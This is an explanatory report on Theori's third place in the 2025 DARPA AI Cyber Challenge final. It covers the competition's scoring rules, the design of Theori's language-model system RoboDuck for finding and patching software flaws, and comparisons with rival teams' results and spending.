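# Theori's third place in the 2025 DARPA AI Cyber Challenge final

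## The competition and how its final was scored

On 8 August 2025 the security firm Theori took third place in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year US government competition for cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find, prove and repair software vulnerabilities without human help. Theori's system, RoboDuck, scored 210.68 points and earned the firm $1.5 million. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, won easily. Trail of Bits, a small New York security company, came second, 8.67 points ahead of Theori. Andrew Carney, the competition's programme manager, announced the results at DEF CON 33, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. His slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, include the full scoreboard:

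| Place | Team | Points | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta | 392.76 | $4 million |
| 2 | Trail of Bits | 219.35 | $3 million |
| 3 | Theori | 210.68 | $1.5 million |
| 4 | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.70 | – |
| 5 | Shellphish | 135.89 | – |
| 6 | 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.03 | – |
| 7 | Lacrosse | 9.59 | – |

Two US research agencies ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the military, announced it in August 2023. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) joined in March 2024, bringing more prize money and an interest in the software that hospitals depend on. DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016 and in which systems attacked and defended compiled programs that the organisers had written for it. AIxCC instead used the source code of real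 open-source projects and gave the teams access to commercial language models.

Theori is based in Austin, Texas, and has staff in the United States and South Korea. In 2025 its hackers won DEF CON's capture-the-flag tournament for the ninth time and the fourth year running, according to a company press release (Theori, 2025), and some of them had belonged to the team that won the Cyber Grand Challenge. An early version of RoboDuck came first in the AIxCC semifinal of August 2024, with only two employees assigned to the project, according to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024). The top seven teams each received $2 million and a place in the final. Accounts differ on the size of the field. DARPA (2024) wrote of nearly 40 systems. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 42 teams in *SoK*, a study of the competition data, while Theori claimed over 100.

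### Format of the final

The scored round lasted about 143 hours. When it opened, DARPA cut the teams off from their own cloud accounts, so nobody could restart a crashed program or correct a mistake. Each system had $85,000 of Microsoft Azure computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. Its internet access was limited mostly to the organisers' servers, the model providers and the files it needed to build the software under test. Unspent money earned no points, but a submission sent after either budget ran out did not count.

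Zhang and colleagues give the fullest account of the round because they worked from the organisers' own database. But some of them were involved in the competition. Taesoo Kim, the last-named author, led Team Atlanta, and several others worked for Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers. By their count, the round had 53 challenges, of which 48 were scored. The other five had no harness, the small program that passes test inputs to the part of the software being tested. The 48 drew on 24 projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java, ranging in size from 16,000 lines (libexif, which reads the data stored with photographs) to 4.9 million (the network analyser Wireshark). All of them used the tooling of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing means running a program on very many automatically varied inputs until one makes it fail.

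Sixteen challenges were full scans, in which a system had twelve hours to look for flaws anywhere in a project's code. The other 32 were delta scans, in which the system received the code with a proposed change and had six hours to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. An old flaw could count if, for example, the change switched on a configuration option that made the faulty code reachable for the first time. In both formats, a flaw counted only if some input, fed through a harness, made the program crash. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, so each system had to work on several at once.

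### The inserted flaws

The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand as new code modelled on past vulnerabilities, so that the answers could not be in any language model's training data. There were 63 of these synthetic vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Flaws already in the open-source code also counted towards the score, and some challenges contained only these.

Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, described the five curl challenges in *AIxCC curl details*. To insert vulnerabilities, the organisers had added support for three made-up protocols, one named "totallyfineprotocl". The code for each used a null pointer, an address that points nowhere, which crashes the program. They had also added code that copied a web server's "X-Powered-By" header into a 64-byte space without checking its length, a login method that passed text to a formatting function unsafely,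 and a table of seconds that overran if a minute had a leap second. Stenberg was puzzled that the organisers listed no vulnerabilities for the fifth challenge. It was one of those with no inserted flaw, and consisted of a change of some 51,000 lines to curl in which the systems could look for real flaws.

Stenberg found the flaws rather straightforward and suspected that many current tools would catch them. They probably are straightforward to a person reading the code, but Zhang and colleagues report that every finalist failed on two of the three null-pointer flaws. To reach the faulty line, an input had to pass through a cryptographic transformation, AES encryption in one case, and the language models kept getting the computation wrong. The competition scored finding a flaw separately from building an input that triggers it.

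### What earned points

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out four kinds of submission:

| Submission | Content | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability (PoV) | An input that makes the program crash, which shows that a flaw is real | 2, falling to 1 |
| Patch | A change to the source code that removes a vulnerability without breaking the program | 6, falling to 3 |
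| SARIF assessment | A verdict on whether a static-analysis report, in the standard SARIF format, describes a real flaw | 1, falling to 0.5 |
| Bundle | A statement of which PoV, patch and SARIF report concern the same vulnerability | Up to 7, or a loss |

The organisers sent out 13 SARIF reports during the round, eight of them true and five false.

The value of the first three kinds shrank as the clock ran. The full weight applied at the start and half of it at the deadline, with a straight line between:

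$$\tau = 0.5 + \frac{\text{time remaining}}{2 \times \text{total time}}$$

The total time for a PoV or a patch was the length of the challenge, while for a SARIF assessment it started when the organisers sent the report.

Submission time did not directly affect a bundle's score, and a system could revise the bundle freely until the deadline. A bundle that linked a PoV to a patch earned half their combined score, $0.5 \times (v_{\text{PoV}} + v_{\text{patch}})$, and linking a SARIF report as well added 3 points. A report linked only to a PoV earned 1 point, and one linked only to a patch earned 2. The maximum was therefore 7 points for vulnerabilities that had a report and 4 for the rest.

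One wrong link made a bundle's value negative. Under DARPA's formula, any wrong link also reduced the SARIF bonus to zero, so a bundle could lose at most 4 points, although Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to +7. A bundle whose patch fixed nothing lost at most 1 point, half the value of its PoV, because such a patch had a value of zero.

If a system working on a six-hour delta scan submits a PoV after one hour, five hours remain, so $\tau = 0.5 + 5/12 = 0.917$ and the PoV earns $2 \times 0.917 = 1.83$ points. If it submits a working patch after two hours, $\tau = 0.5 + 4/12 = 0.833$ and the patch earns 5.00 points. A correct bundle of the two adds $0.5 \times (1.83 + 5.00) = 3.42$. The total is 10.25 points, out of a possible 12 if everything had been submitted immediately. The PoV alone would have earned only 1.83, because DARPA weighted the scoring toward its stated priority of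 repair over discovery.

### How the organisers tested patches

A patch could change only C or Java source code, and could not modify the harness or the project's tests. DARPA also forbade what it called "Superman defenses", such as fixing a double-free error (the program releases the same piece of memory twice) by deleting every instruction that releases memory.

The organisers applied each patch to the original code, rebuilt the program and ran its functional tests. After the deadline, they ran the patched program on their own PoVs for that vulnerability and all those submitted by the teams. The patch scored only if it stopped all the crashes. In the example in DARPA's guide, four teams and the organisers supply ten PoVs, five of which trigger the same vulnerability. A patch for it has to withstand all five, including PoVs that are unavailable to the system that produced it, so blocking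 a single known input is a poor strategy.

In the final, a system could also submit a patch without a PoV of its own. The semifinal had required one, which held back systems that were good at fixing vulnerabilities but poor at finding them.

If a system sent several patches for one challenge, the organisers picked the smallest set that fixed the most vulnerabilities. They preferred patches aimed at a single vulnerability and, when patches were equivalent, chose the latest. Every other patch counted as a mistake, even if it worked.

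### The accuracy multiplier

Mistakes reduced the score through a multiplier. For each challenge the organisers added up the points from all four kinds of submission and multiplied the sum by

$$AM = 1 - (1 - r)^4$$

where $r$ is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. The fourth power makes the penalty mild at first and then steep. A system that is right 90% of the time loses a hundredth of one per cent of its points. At 50% it loses 6%, at 40% it loses 13%, at 25% it loses 32%, and at 10% it loses 66%.

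Much then depends on what counts as a mistake:

| | Accurate | Inaccurate | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoV | One working PoV per vulnerability | A PoV whose crash the organisers cannot reproduce | A working duplicate |
| Patch | A patch in the chosen set | A patch that does not apply or build, fixes no known vulnerability, or duplicates another | A patch that builds but fails the functional tests |
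| SARIF assessment | The last verdict on a report, if right | A wrong verdict, or an earlier one that the system replaced | – |
| Bundle | A correct bundle, one per vulnerability | A wrong or duplicate bundle | – |

The organisers excused duplicate PoVs because a second crashing input makes the test for patches stricter, whereas a second patch for the same flaw only gives the software's maintainers more to read. They also excused patches that failed the functional tests, because developers ordinarily revise a fix after automatic tests reject it, and a system might have been unable to run those tests itself.

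A duplicate patch could reduce a team's score in two ways. It lowered $r$, and because the latest patch was normally the one that scored, it could also replace an earlier, more valuable one. In the six-hour example, a second patch for the same flaw after four hours would cut the patch's value from 5.00 points to 4.00. Detecting duplicates before submission became a separate task, and the teams had little time for it because DARPA issued the final version of the guide on 6 June 2025, twenty days before the scored round was due to open. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas, a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, recalled that very close to the submission deadline the team built two extra components to filter out duplicate patches.

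The multiplier applied to each challenge separately. In the earlier example, a system earned 10.25 points from a PoV, a patch and a bundle, all accurate. Adding three useless patches would lower $r$ to 0.5 and the score to 9.61. Nine would lower the score to 7.01, and 27 to 3.52. If the system had two such challenges and submitted 54 useless patches, spreading them evenly would leave it with 7.05 of its 20.50 points. Sending all 54 to one challenge would cut that challenge's score to 1.99 but leave the other intact, for a total of 12.24. Overall accuracy is 10% in both cases, so a team's deduction also depended on which challenges its mistakes fell in and how many points were at stake there. The multiplier decided second place, because Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before it was applied.

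### What the seven systems achieved together

Together, the finalists found 54 of the synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 43. At DEF CON, Carney said 70 had been inserted, which made the rates 77% found and 61% patched, and Axios reported those percentages. After the organisers reviewed their count, DARPA corrected the total to 63 in an editor's note to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which raised the rates to 86% and 68%. The host of DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode of 22 September, still used 70. The corrected announcement wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities that teams identified. It is the share of all 63, and the teams patched 80% of the 54 they found.

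In the semifinal, the competing systems together found 22 of 59 synthetic vulnerabilities (37%) and patched 15 (25%). The systems improved a great deal in the year before the final, but the final's conditions were also easier. In the semifinal, each system had four hours and $100 of model credits per project, and it could not score for patching a vulnerability it had failed to trigger.

Not all the flaws in the final were hard to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, for up to six hours on the harnesses that led to a synthetic vulnerability, and it found 34 of the 63. This was a laboratory test limited to those harnesses, whereas in a live round a system had to choose among dozens. The finalists found 22 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java, where the fuzzer found only four of 23.

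## How Theori's system found, proved and patched flaws

RoboDuck used language models for most of the work that older systems did by fuzzing. Theori (2025) described the design in a blog post, *AI Cyber Challenge and Theori's RoboDuck*. The team knew the conventional methods well but kept them as a backup, partly because a system built on language models would improve whenever the models did, and partly because the team found this approach the most exciting. Most of RoboDuck's components are agents, in which a language model repeatedly calls a tool, receives the result and chooses the next step until it finishes its task.

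Each suspected bug moves through the system as a short report that names a function and a possible fault. One report concerned FreeRDP, an open-source program of about 500,000 lines for controlling a computer remotely. The organisers had inserted flaws into the copy they supplied for a practice round, but this was a real flaw in the original program. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) includes the log of the agents' work on it.

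### Where the suspected bugs came from

The FreeRDP report came from Infer, Meta's static analyser, which examines code without running it. Infer works out what values a variable can hold as it passes between functions, and generally reports an operation it cannot prove safe. In this case, it could not determine limits on either integer in a subtraction, so it reported that the result might overflow. The report gave little more than a file, a function and a line number.

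About 99.9% of Infer's reports were false by Theori's criteria. Infer also missed real flaws because of its own bugs, some of which Theori fixed. It has to monitor a program's compilation. This was simple enough to arrange for C, but the version of RoboDuck in the final did not use Infer for Java.

The system also used language models to check the code directly, in two ways. It gave a model either a single function with little context or several whole files, grouped by related code so that the model could detect faults that arise between functions. Two different models did each kind of check. The projects were too large for agents to explore line by line, so the system used one request and one answer for each piece of code. This method found several bugs that conventional tools had missed, but it also reported many false ones.

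Delta scans were easier because the suspect code was already marked out. Two agents examined each change in parallel, one of them using a version with the seemingly irrelevant parts removed. For every flaw, they had to state what an input must contain to trigger it. According to Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025), this requirement was mainly meant to make the model consider whether any harness could reach the flaw. In one example, a change to the web server nginx contained three flaws, and the agent reported exactly those three.

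Fuzzing was the remaining source of bugs. RoboDuck ran libFuzzer, a standard fuzzer, on each project's own harnesses, starting where possible from sample files that Theori had collected before the competition. When the fuzzer failed to reach large parts of the code, an agent wrote inputs to reach them. RoboDuck grouped the crashes by the functions that were running at the time. An agent then wrote a report on each group and compared it with the bugs already recorded.

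### The two-stage filter

With so many false reports, RoboDuck could not investigate every report, so it first had a language model label each one from static analysis "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it might produce next. RoboDuck used the probability of the label as a score between 0 and 1 to rank the reports. It took several samples because the same request can return slightly different probabilities. This cost around $0.001 per report.

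An agent with tools for browsing the source code then examined the best-scoring reports, at about $0.50 each. It rejected those it judged false and added detail to the rest. It examined at most the top 20% of reports, and fewer if it reached the spending cap for that challenge.

For 10,000 reports, scoring costs $10 and the agent's examination of the top 2,000 costs up to $1,000. Sending all 10,000 to the agent would cost $5,000. The cap was necessary because $50,000 of model credits spread over 53 challenges comes to about $940 each, which is less than even the capped total of $1,010. If all 10,000 reports came from Infer, about ten would be real, so even a perfect ranking would leave the agent with 1,990 false ones to reject. If the report of a real flaw ranked below the cut-off, the agent did not examine it, although the fuzzer might still find the flaw.

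The published logs show somewhat higher prices. For a backdoor that the organisers had hidden in FreeRDP under scrambled code, scoring cost $0.004 and gave the maximum score. The agent, running on OpenAI's small o4-mini model, then traced how network data reached the backdoor and listed the conditions an input had to meet, which cost about $0.80. At those prices, 10,000 reports would cost $1,640.

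### Building an input that crashes the program

A report that passed both stages went to the agents that wrote PoVs. A harness accepts only a string of bytes, which may have to represent something complex, such as a login message with a username and password. So an agent first wrote an input encoder, a Python function that packs such values into the bytes the harness expects. To test it, the agent could encode a known username, pause the program in a debugger and check that the right variable held that name. RoboDuck saved the encoder and reused it for every later bug reached through the same harness.

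The agent writing the PoV could use the source code and debugger only by questioning two other agents, one that searched the code and one that ran the program in the debugger. It received only their answers. Theori chose this arrangement because a model can take in a limited amount of text and works less well when much of it is irrelevant. For the same reason, the code-searching agent had narrow tools that could fetch a definition, list the places that mention a name, or read about 50 lines around a given point. With an ordinary command line, an agent might search the Linux source for the word "main" and get back 9 megabytes. When a PoV agent had failed several times, RoboDuck instructed it to suggest three possible reasons and test each with the debugger.

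Three proof-of-vulnerability (PoV) agents worked on each bug in parallel, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and on OpenAI's o3. As soon as one crashed the program, RoboDuck stopped the other two. Running three agents at once cost more but saved time, which mattered because submissions lost value by the minute.

In the FreeRDP case, the faulty subtraction was in code that reads a client's description of its monitors during connection setup. The PoV agent asked which harness could reach that code and requested an encoder, which helped little. It found no existing test files to modify, so it sent a minimal input to see how far it would get. The debugging agent found that FreeRDP had rejected the input early because the input lacked an identifier that the protocol requires, and explained where the identifier belonged. RoboDuck could not search the internet, so it relied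 on its models' existing knowledge of such protocols. The code-searching agent ran out of turns on several questions, and the PoV agent had to ask them again in simpler terms. After 40 minutes and about $4.25, the PoV agent produced an input that triggered the overflow.

Fuzzing had never found this flaw, though Theori had run libFuzzer on many cores for many hours. RoboDuck spotted the flaw in several test runs but rarely managed to trigger it. Theori selected its examples from more than 100 gigabytes of logs, so they show what the agents could do on a good run but are weak evidence of how often they did it.

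Another log records an agent's work on Apache Tika, a Java program that extracts text from files. According to one report, a malicious zip archive could make Tika reach files outside the intended folder. Tika handled the zip files safely, so the agent failed repeatedly. It then switched to a different harness and built a tar archive, which worked the first time. Python has ready-made libraries for both formats, whereas a fuzzer would have to produce a valid archive by altering bytes. Testing a single project cost hundreds of dollars, much of it spent on false reports or on attempts that RoboDuck stopped because another agent had succeeded.

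### Patching before the proof arrived

RoboDuck started writing a patch and a PoV at the same time. Under the scoring rules, waiting 40 minutes for a PoV in a six-hour delta scan would have reduced the patch's score by a third of a point, or by half a point counting its share of the bundle. Starting early also let RoboDuck submit a patch, under certain conditions, for a bug it never managed to trigger.

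The disadvantage was that RoboDuck had nothing to test an early patch against. Whenever it later found a PoV or a crashing fuzzer input for the same bug, it ran the patched program on that input. If the program still crashed, RoboDuck patched the bug again, using the new input as a test.

This step went differently for two bugs in SQLite, a database engine built into browsers, phones and cars. Both were real flaws in an extension that lets database queries read and write zip archives, and SQLite's developers fixed them on 5 August 2025. One made the program write past the end of a block of memory. Infer or a model had produced only a low-confidence report of it, but the filtering agent added enough detail to make the proof of vulnerability (PoV) easy to produce. RoboDuck wrote its first patch before that PoV existed. The patch was incomplete, so RoboDuck had to write another.

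The other SQLite bug made the program read past the end of a block. Its PoV was harder to build because the agent had to work out how to load an archive from inside a query, and then construct one that was damaged in the right place but valid enough for SQLite to open. The early patch stopped that crash too, so RoboDuck kept it.

Models often get the line numbers in a patch wrong, so RoboDuck compared the surrounding text with the source file to find where the patch belonged, and corrected small discrepancies. The matching could fail when similar code appeared more than once. In a log for nginx, the agent's patches kept failing for that reason until it split the change into four.

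Zhang and colleagues describe the list of suspected bugs as the centre of the design. RoboDuck also used the list to assess the organisers' SARIF reports. If a report matched a bug on the list, RoboDuck could call it correct. If not, RoboDuck submitted "incorrect" and changed the verdict if new evidence appeared.

### Other teams' designs

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, relied on having many independent ways to do each job, so that if one component was bad at something, another might do it. Several bug-finding modules exchanged test inputs. Atlantis also had eight patching agents of different designs, and it stopped work on a flaw once any of them produced a valid patch. It used conventional techniques that RoboDuck lacked, such as directed fuzzing, which steers the fuzzer towards chosen parts of the code.

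Trail of Bits left fewer decisions to language models than Theori did. Its engineers divided each job into fixed steps in advance and used the models only where ordinary tools fell short. In its system, Buttercup, four agents handled a patch in a set order: one looked for the cause, one chose a strategy, one wrote the code and one reviewed failures. The team avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it thought mid-range ones would do if the steps were small enough. In the Tika case, by contrast, the agent in Theori's RoboDuck chose for itself to switch to another harness and file format.

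There is some evidence that the models were a better use of effort than directed fuzzing for delta scans. Zhang and colleagues found that every delta-scan flaw discovered by Team Atlanta or 42-b3yond-6ug, the two teams with directed fuzzing, was also found by at least one team without it.

Theori also claimed that RoboDuck was the only finalist with a full pipeline for PoVs that needed no fuzzing, symbolic execution (working out inputs by solving equations) or related techniques. Its further claim that no other team had used language models to write PoVs directly is wrong. Five of the seven finalists had agents that did so, by Zhang and colleagues' count, and the fourth-placed team relied on them heavily.

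*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes that team's method, including the following steps, which do not require fuzzing. For a delta scan, a model received the changed code and the harness and wrote a Python script to produce an input. The system ran the harness once on that input. If nothing crashed, the model received the program's output and a record of which code ran, and tried again, up to five times by default before another model took over. For a full scan, conventional analysis first listed the functions that a harness could reach, and models then ranked them by how likely they were to contain a flaw.

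In the three practice rounds, models found nearly all of the team's PoVs and libFuzzer only one or two. This evidence comes only from practice, and it does not show how a stronger fuzzer would have done, because the team used no other. But it is enough to refute Theori's claim of uniqueness, which Theori made on the day of the results, probably before it could study its rivals' code. RoboDuck did have more tooling for the task than Fuzzing Brain, including reusable encoders and an agent with a debugger, though Team Atlanta and Shellphish also gave their PoV agents debuggers.

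### The code release and Xint

The rules required finalists to publish their systems, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's technical report. Theori released RoboDuck's code and agent logs in August 2025. Other developers may find the code hard to use because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, all the finalists designed their systems for clusters of cloud machines and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge.

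The commercial successor to Theori's system is Xint Code, which the company launched in December 2025 and which needs no harness. Theori's *Announcing Xint Code* (2025) reports that the tool, with no human intervention, found critical flaws in the databases Redis, PostgreSQL and MariaDB and beat every human team in the database category of ZeroDay Cloud, a hacking contest. One of the PostgreSQL flaws dated from 2005, according to CSO Online's *AI finds 20-year-old bugs in PostgreSQL and MariaDB*, and the maintainers of PostgreSQL and MariaDB have since issued patches. In April 2026 Xint announced a critical flaw in CPython, the standard version of the Python language, which had taken less than 45 minutes of human work to find, assess and fix. The same month it disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that gives an attacker full administrator rights on major Linux distributions. Flaws in Apple's operating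 systems and Android followed, and in November the company published nginx2root, a set of five critical vulnerabilities in nginx. On 30 September 2026 Xint announced that DARPA had chosen it to look for flaws in messaging applications used in military communications.

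## What Theori found and patched, compared with the other finalists

Theori found more vulnerabilities and produced one more working patch than Trail of Bits, which finished just ahead of it. The points below come from the scoreboard Carney presented at DEF CON. Brackets show how many accurate submissions earned the points.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF assessments | Bundles | Total after deduction |
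|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.71 (43) | 171.10 (31) | 5.99 (6) | 136.38 (35) | 392.76 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.49 (28) | 101.21 (19) | 1.00 (1) | 65.29 (19) | 219.35 |
| Theori | 58.12 (34) | 110.34 (20) | 4.97 (5) | 53.57 (17) | 210.68 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54.81 (28) | 77.60 (14) | 6.52 (7) | 28.28 (8) | 153.70 |
| Shellphish | 47.94 (28) | 54.31 (11) | 8.47 (9) | 25.29 (7) | 135.89 |
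| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.37 (41) | 14.22 (3) | 9.80 (10) | 10.97 (4) | 105.03 |
| Lacrosse | 1.68 (1) | 5.43 (1) | 0.00 (0) | 3.62 (1) | 9.59 |

The category points are from before the accuracy deduction, so they add up to more than the total. The counts are unofficial and were calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures for the number of submissions that counted in each category and the percentage that were accurate. For example, Trail of Bits' 24 patches at 79.2% come to 19. Some of the SARIF figures are inconsistent, so that column uses the smallest count that could have earned the points. The results match two teams' own reports. Trail of Bits (2025) claimed 28 vulnerabilities and 19 patches, and FuzzingBrain, which placed fourth, claimed 28 vulnerabilities.

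Theori beat Trail of Bits in every category except bundles, where it had two fewer correct ones and lost points on two wrong ones. Team Atlanta was well ahead of both. 42-b3yond-6ug proved 41 vulnerabilities, more than anyone but Team Atlanta, but scored with only three patches. It lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code.

Theori also reported 34 vulnerabilities "in real-world software" in its press release. The software was real, but the organisers had inserted most of the flaws. Theori added that some were zero-days but did not give a number.

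The points also show roughly when each team submitted, because the value of a submission fell linearly until the deadline. Theori's PoVs earned an average of 1.71 points out of a possible 2, which means the average PoV arrived 29% of the way through the time allowed. Its patches averaged 5.52 out of 6, which puts them at 16%. RoboDuck's patches therefore tended to come before its PoVs, as one would expect from a system that started both at once, although the flaws it managed to patch may also have been the easier ones. Trail of Bits submitted in the usual order, with PoVs at 13% and patches at 22%.

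### Java and C

Theori did best in Java. Zhang and colleagues split the scores by language, after the accuracy deduction:

| | Theori | Team Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Java, PoVs only | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| Java, all categories | 106.3 | 122.1 |
| C, PoVs only | 22.7 | 52.6 |
| C, all categories | 104.4 | 270.6 |

No team scored more than Theori for Java PoVs, and only Team Atlanta had a higher total Java score. RoboDuck's design probably helped, because its agents could write Python scripts to build structured files such as PDFs, spreadsheets and archives, which many of the Java programs read.

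The first version of the study, from February 2026, called Java the fairer comparison, with good reason. The organisers released 22 of the 23 inserted Java flaws in the first two of the seven phases, when all the leading systems were still running, while more than a third of the C flaws came later, when some had stopped. But Team Atlanta's system failed without warning on every challenge drawn from Apache POI, a library that reads Microsoft Office files and contained seven of the 23 Java flaws. Theori might not have kept its 4.6-point lead in Java PoVs if Team Atlanta's system had worked on POI.

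In the version published at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Zhang and colleagues no longer make the claim about Java. They warn that a low score may reflect weak ability, a breakdown or a choice of strategy, and that one cannot tell which from the data. A high score is at least some evidence that the design worked, so Theori's Java result is better evidence about RoboDuck than its C result.

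Some of the C flaws also tested bookkeeping more than analysis. In shadowsocks-libev, a program for bypassing internet censorship, the organisers put five flaws into a single function, a few lines apart. Systems that sorted crashes by function treated the flaws as duplicates and kept only one. RoboDuck also grouped crashes by function, so it risked the same mistake. In the video decoder dav1d, the flaw showed up only under a particular error-checking tool, and only Trail of Bits handled it correctly.

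### System failures during the final

Theori's score stopped growing after phase 4, and Trail of Bits' after phase 3. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a full scan of Wireshark in phase 3 damaged both systems. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up about 20.9 GB each once compiled, and the total of nearly a terabyte could fill the disks of a system that did not manage its storage carefully. The researchers also found in Theori's logs that RoboDuck was still reporting language-model activity on phase 1 challenges during phase 3, so it was apparently failing to clear away finished work.

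Neither explanation is certain. The teams chose which logs to send to the organisers, and each system ran on many machines, so a message could be missing for several reasons.

Stability seems to explain less of the gap between Theori and Team Atlanta than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They attribute most of the gaps in the final scores to it, but they list only eight of the 63 inserted flaws in phases 5 to 7: six in Wireshark and one each in the compression tool xz and the Java logging library Log4j. A flaw was worth at most 12 points for a PoV, a patch and a bundle. Including the SARIF reports from those phases, a perfect and instantaneous performance would have earned 111 points, and Theori finished 182 points behind. However, Theori may already have been losing points in phase 3, where the Wireshark scan alone contained six flaws.

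Theori finished 8.67 points behind Trail of Bits in second place, less than the value of one flaw found, patched and bundled promptly. Each team submitted nothing in at least three phases. Many of the points they missed were not hard to get, since an ordinary fuzzer could find most of the Wireshark flaws. The organisers' notes show that they meant these flaws to test patching and duplicate handling.

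Nearly every team had some failure of this kind. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory, and after that its system produced only PoVs for a single vulnerability, more than 1,200 of them. Shellphish set its language-model budget incorrectly. *AIxCC Final and Team Atlanta* describes a line of code, meant to protect the harnesses, that prevented Team Atlanta's system from patching any file with "fuzz" in its path. Hours before the submission deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects. It fixed the line, but learned after the final that none of the scored projects had such a name.

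Zhang and colleagues tested what a simpler system could have done by giving two patching agents the crashing inputs for all 63 inserted flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, correctly patched 33, and a minimal agent taken from Team Atlanta's system patched 31. They concluded that a system that reliably combined ordinary fuzzing with this kind of patching could have finished in the top three. This is plausible because Theori came third with 34 PoVs and 20 patches, but the agents had an easier task than the finalists, since they were given a working PoV for every flaw and didn't have to run unattended for six days.

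The experiment also casts some doubt on the patch counts. Claude Code's patches for 53 flaws passed the automatic tests, but human reviewers rejected the patches for 20 of them. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The organisers' test, which used PoVs from every team, was stricter, but it would miss a patch that changed the program's behaviour in a way the functional tests did not cover. Some of the patches that scored, including Theori's, could have similar faults.

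### Real-world vulnerabilities

There are three totals for the real-world vulnerabilities that the finalists found:

| Source | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, August 2025 | 18 (6 in C, 12 in Java) | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 25 (10 in C, 15 in Java) | 12 |
| Woeste, 2026 | 27 | – |

DARPA published its figures on the day of the results, and noted that maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws during the competition. Zhang and colleagues used data that the organisers continued to update. *Hack to the Future* (2026), by Helen Woeste, reports that the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit, arranged for the security firm Ada Logics to check the findings before anyone reported them to maintainers, and that Ada Logics reproduced 27 of them.

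Theori won an award for finding the most real-world vulnerabilities in Java. Neither its press release nor the awards slides give the number, but Team Atlanta's results allow an estimate. Team Atlanta won the award for the most real-world vulnerabilities overall and reported six, three of them in Java. If neither award was shared, Theori found at least four in Java and no more than five altogether. The estimate is uncertain because the teams may have counted differently. FuzzingBrain also claims six, and Team Atlanta's six include a flaw in SQLite from the semifinal. The real flaws in SQLite and FreeRDP that Theori used to illustrate RoboDuck's work are not part of the final's total.

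Team Atlanta also credits Theori with three correct patches for which RoboDuck had no PoV. These are probably the same three that the slides mark as made without a PoV, among 11 patches for real-world vulnerabilities, all in Java. Theori's 20 scoring patches and 17 correct bundles also differ by three, although a bundle did not have to contain a patch. The organisers presumably confirmed the three patches with PoVs from other teams. Team Atlanta's system could also patch without a PoV, but the team had decided after long debate not to let it. After the final, the team wrote that it wanted to explore the method further.

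It is less clear how much the Java findings mattered. Thirteen of the 15 on Zhang and colleagues' list were in POI and PDFBox, a library for PDF files, and most of the 15 were stack overflows or out-of-memory errors. Such flaws usually let a malicious file crash a program but not take control of it. POI's maintainers do not treat such crashes as security problems, and in their documentation they tell users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents". Woeste's list of affected projects includes neither library.

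She also says some findings had little effect because Google's OSS-Fuzz had already reported one and several projects had fixed others before Ada Logics contacted them. She thinks this happened because the projects already had the competition's harnesses, and routine fuzzing with them had found the same bugs.

Tyler Nighswander, who spoke for Theori on DARPA's podcast, said the team had been fairly confident of solving whatever bugs the organisers inserted. It was surprised that its test runs kept finding real, current bugs unknown to the software's developers.

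### Spending and awards

Theori spent the least of the three prize-winning teams in total, per point and per scoring patch, although Trail of Bits spent slightly less on computing. The first three columns below are Zhang and colleagues' figures, and the last two are calculated from those figures and the scoreboard.

| Team | Computing | Language models | Total | Per point | Per scoring patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
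| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | $263 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | $181 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | $151 | $1,600 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | $491 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | $425 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | $379 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | $813 | $7,800 |

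Theori won a second award, "Thrifty", for spending the least per vulnerability patched. The awards are a weak basis for comparing teams, because every finalist received two, for achievements as different as making the most correct SARIF assessments and scoring within five minutes of a challenge opening. Still, Theori spent about half as much on language models as Trail of Bits and well under half as much as Team Atlanta, even though RoboDuck's design called for heavy use of them. About $8,200 of the $11,500 Theori spent on models went to OpenAI, whose o3 and o4-mini were among RoboDuck's three most-used models.

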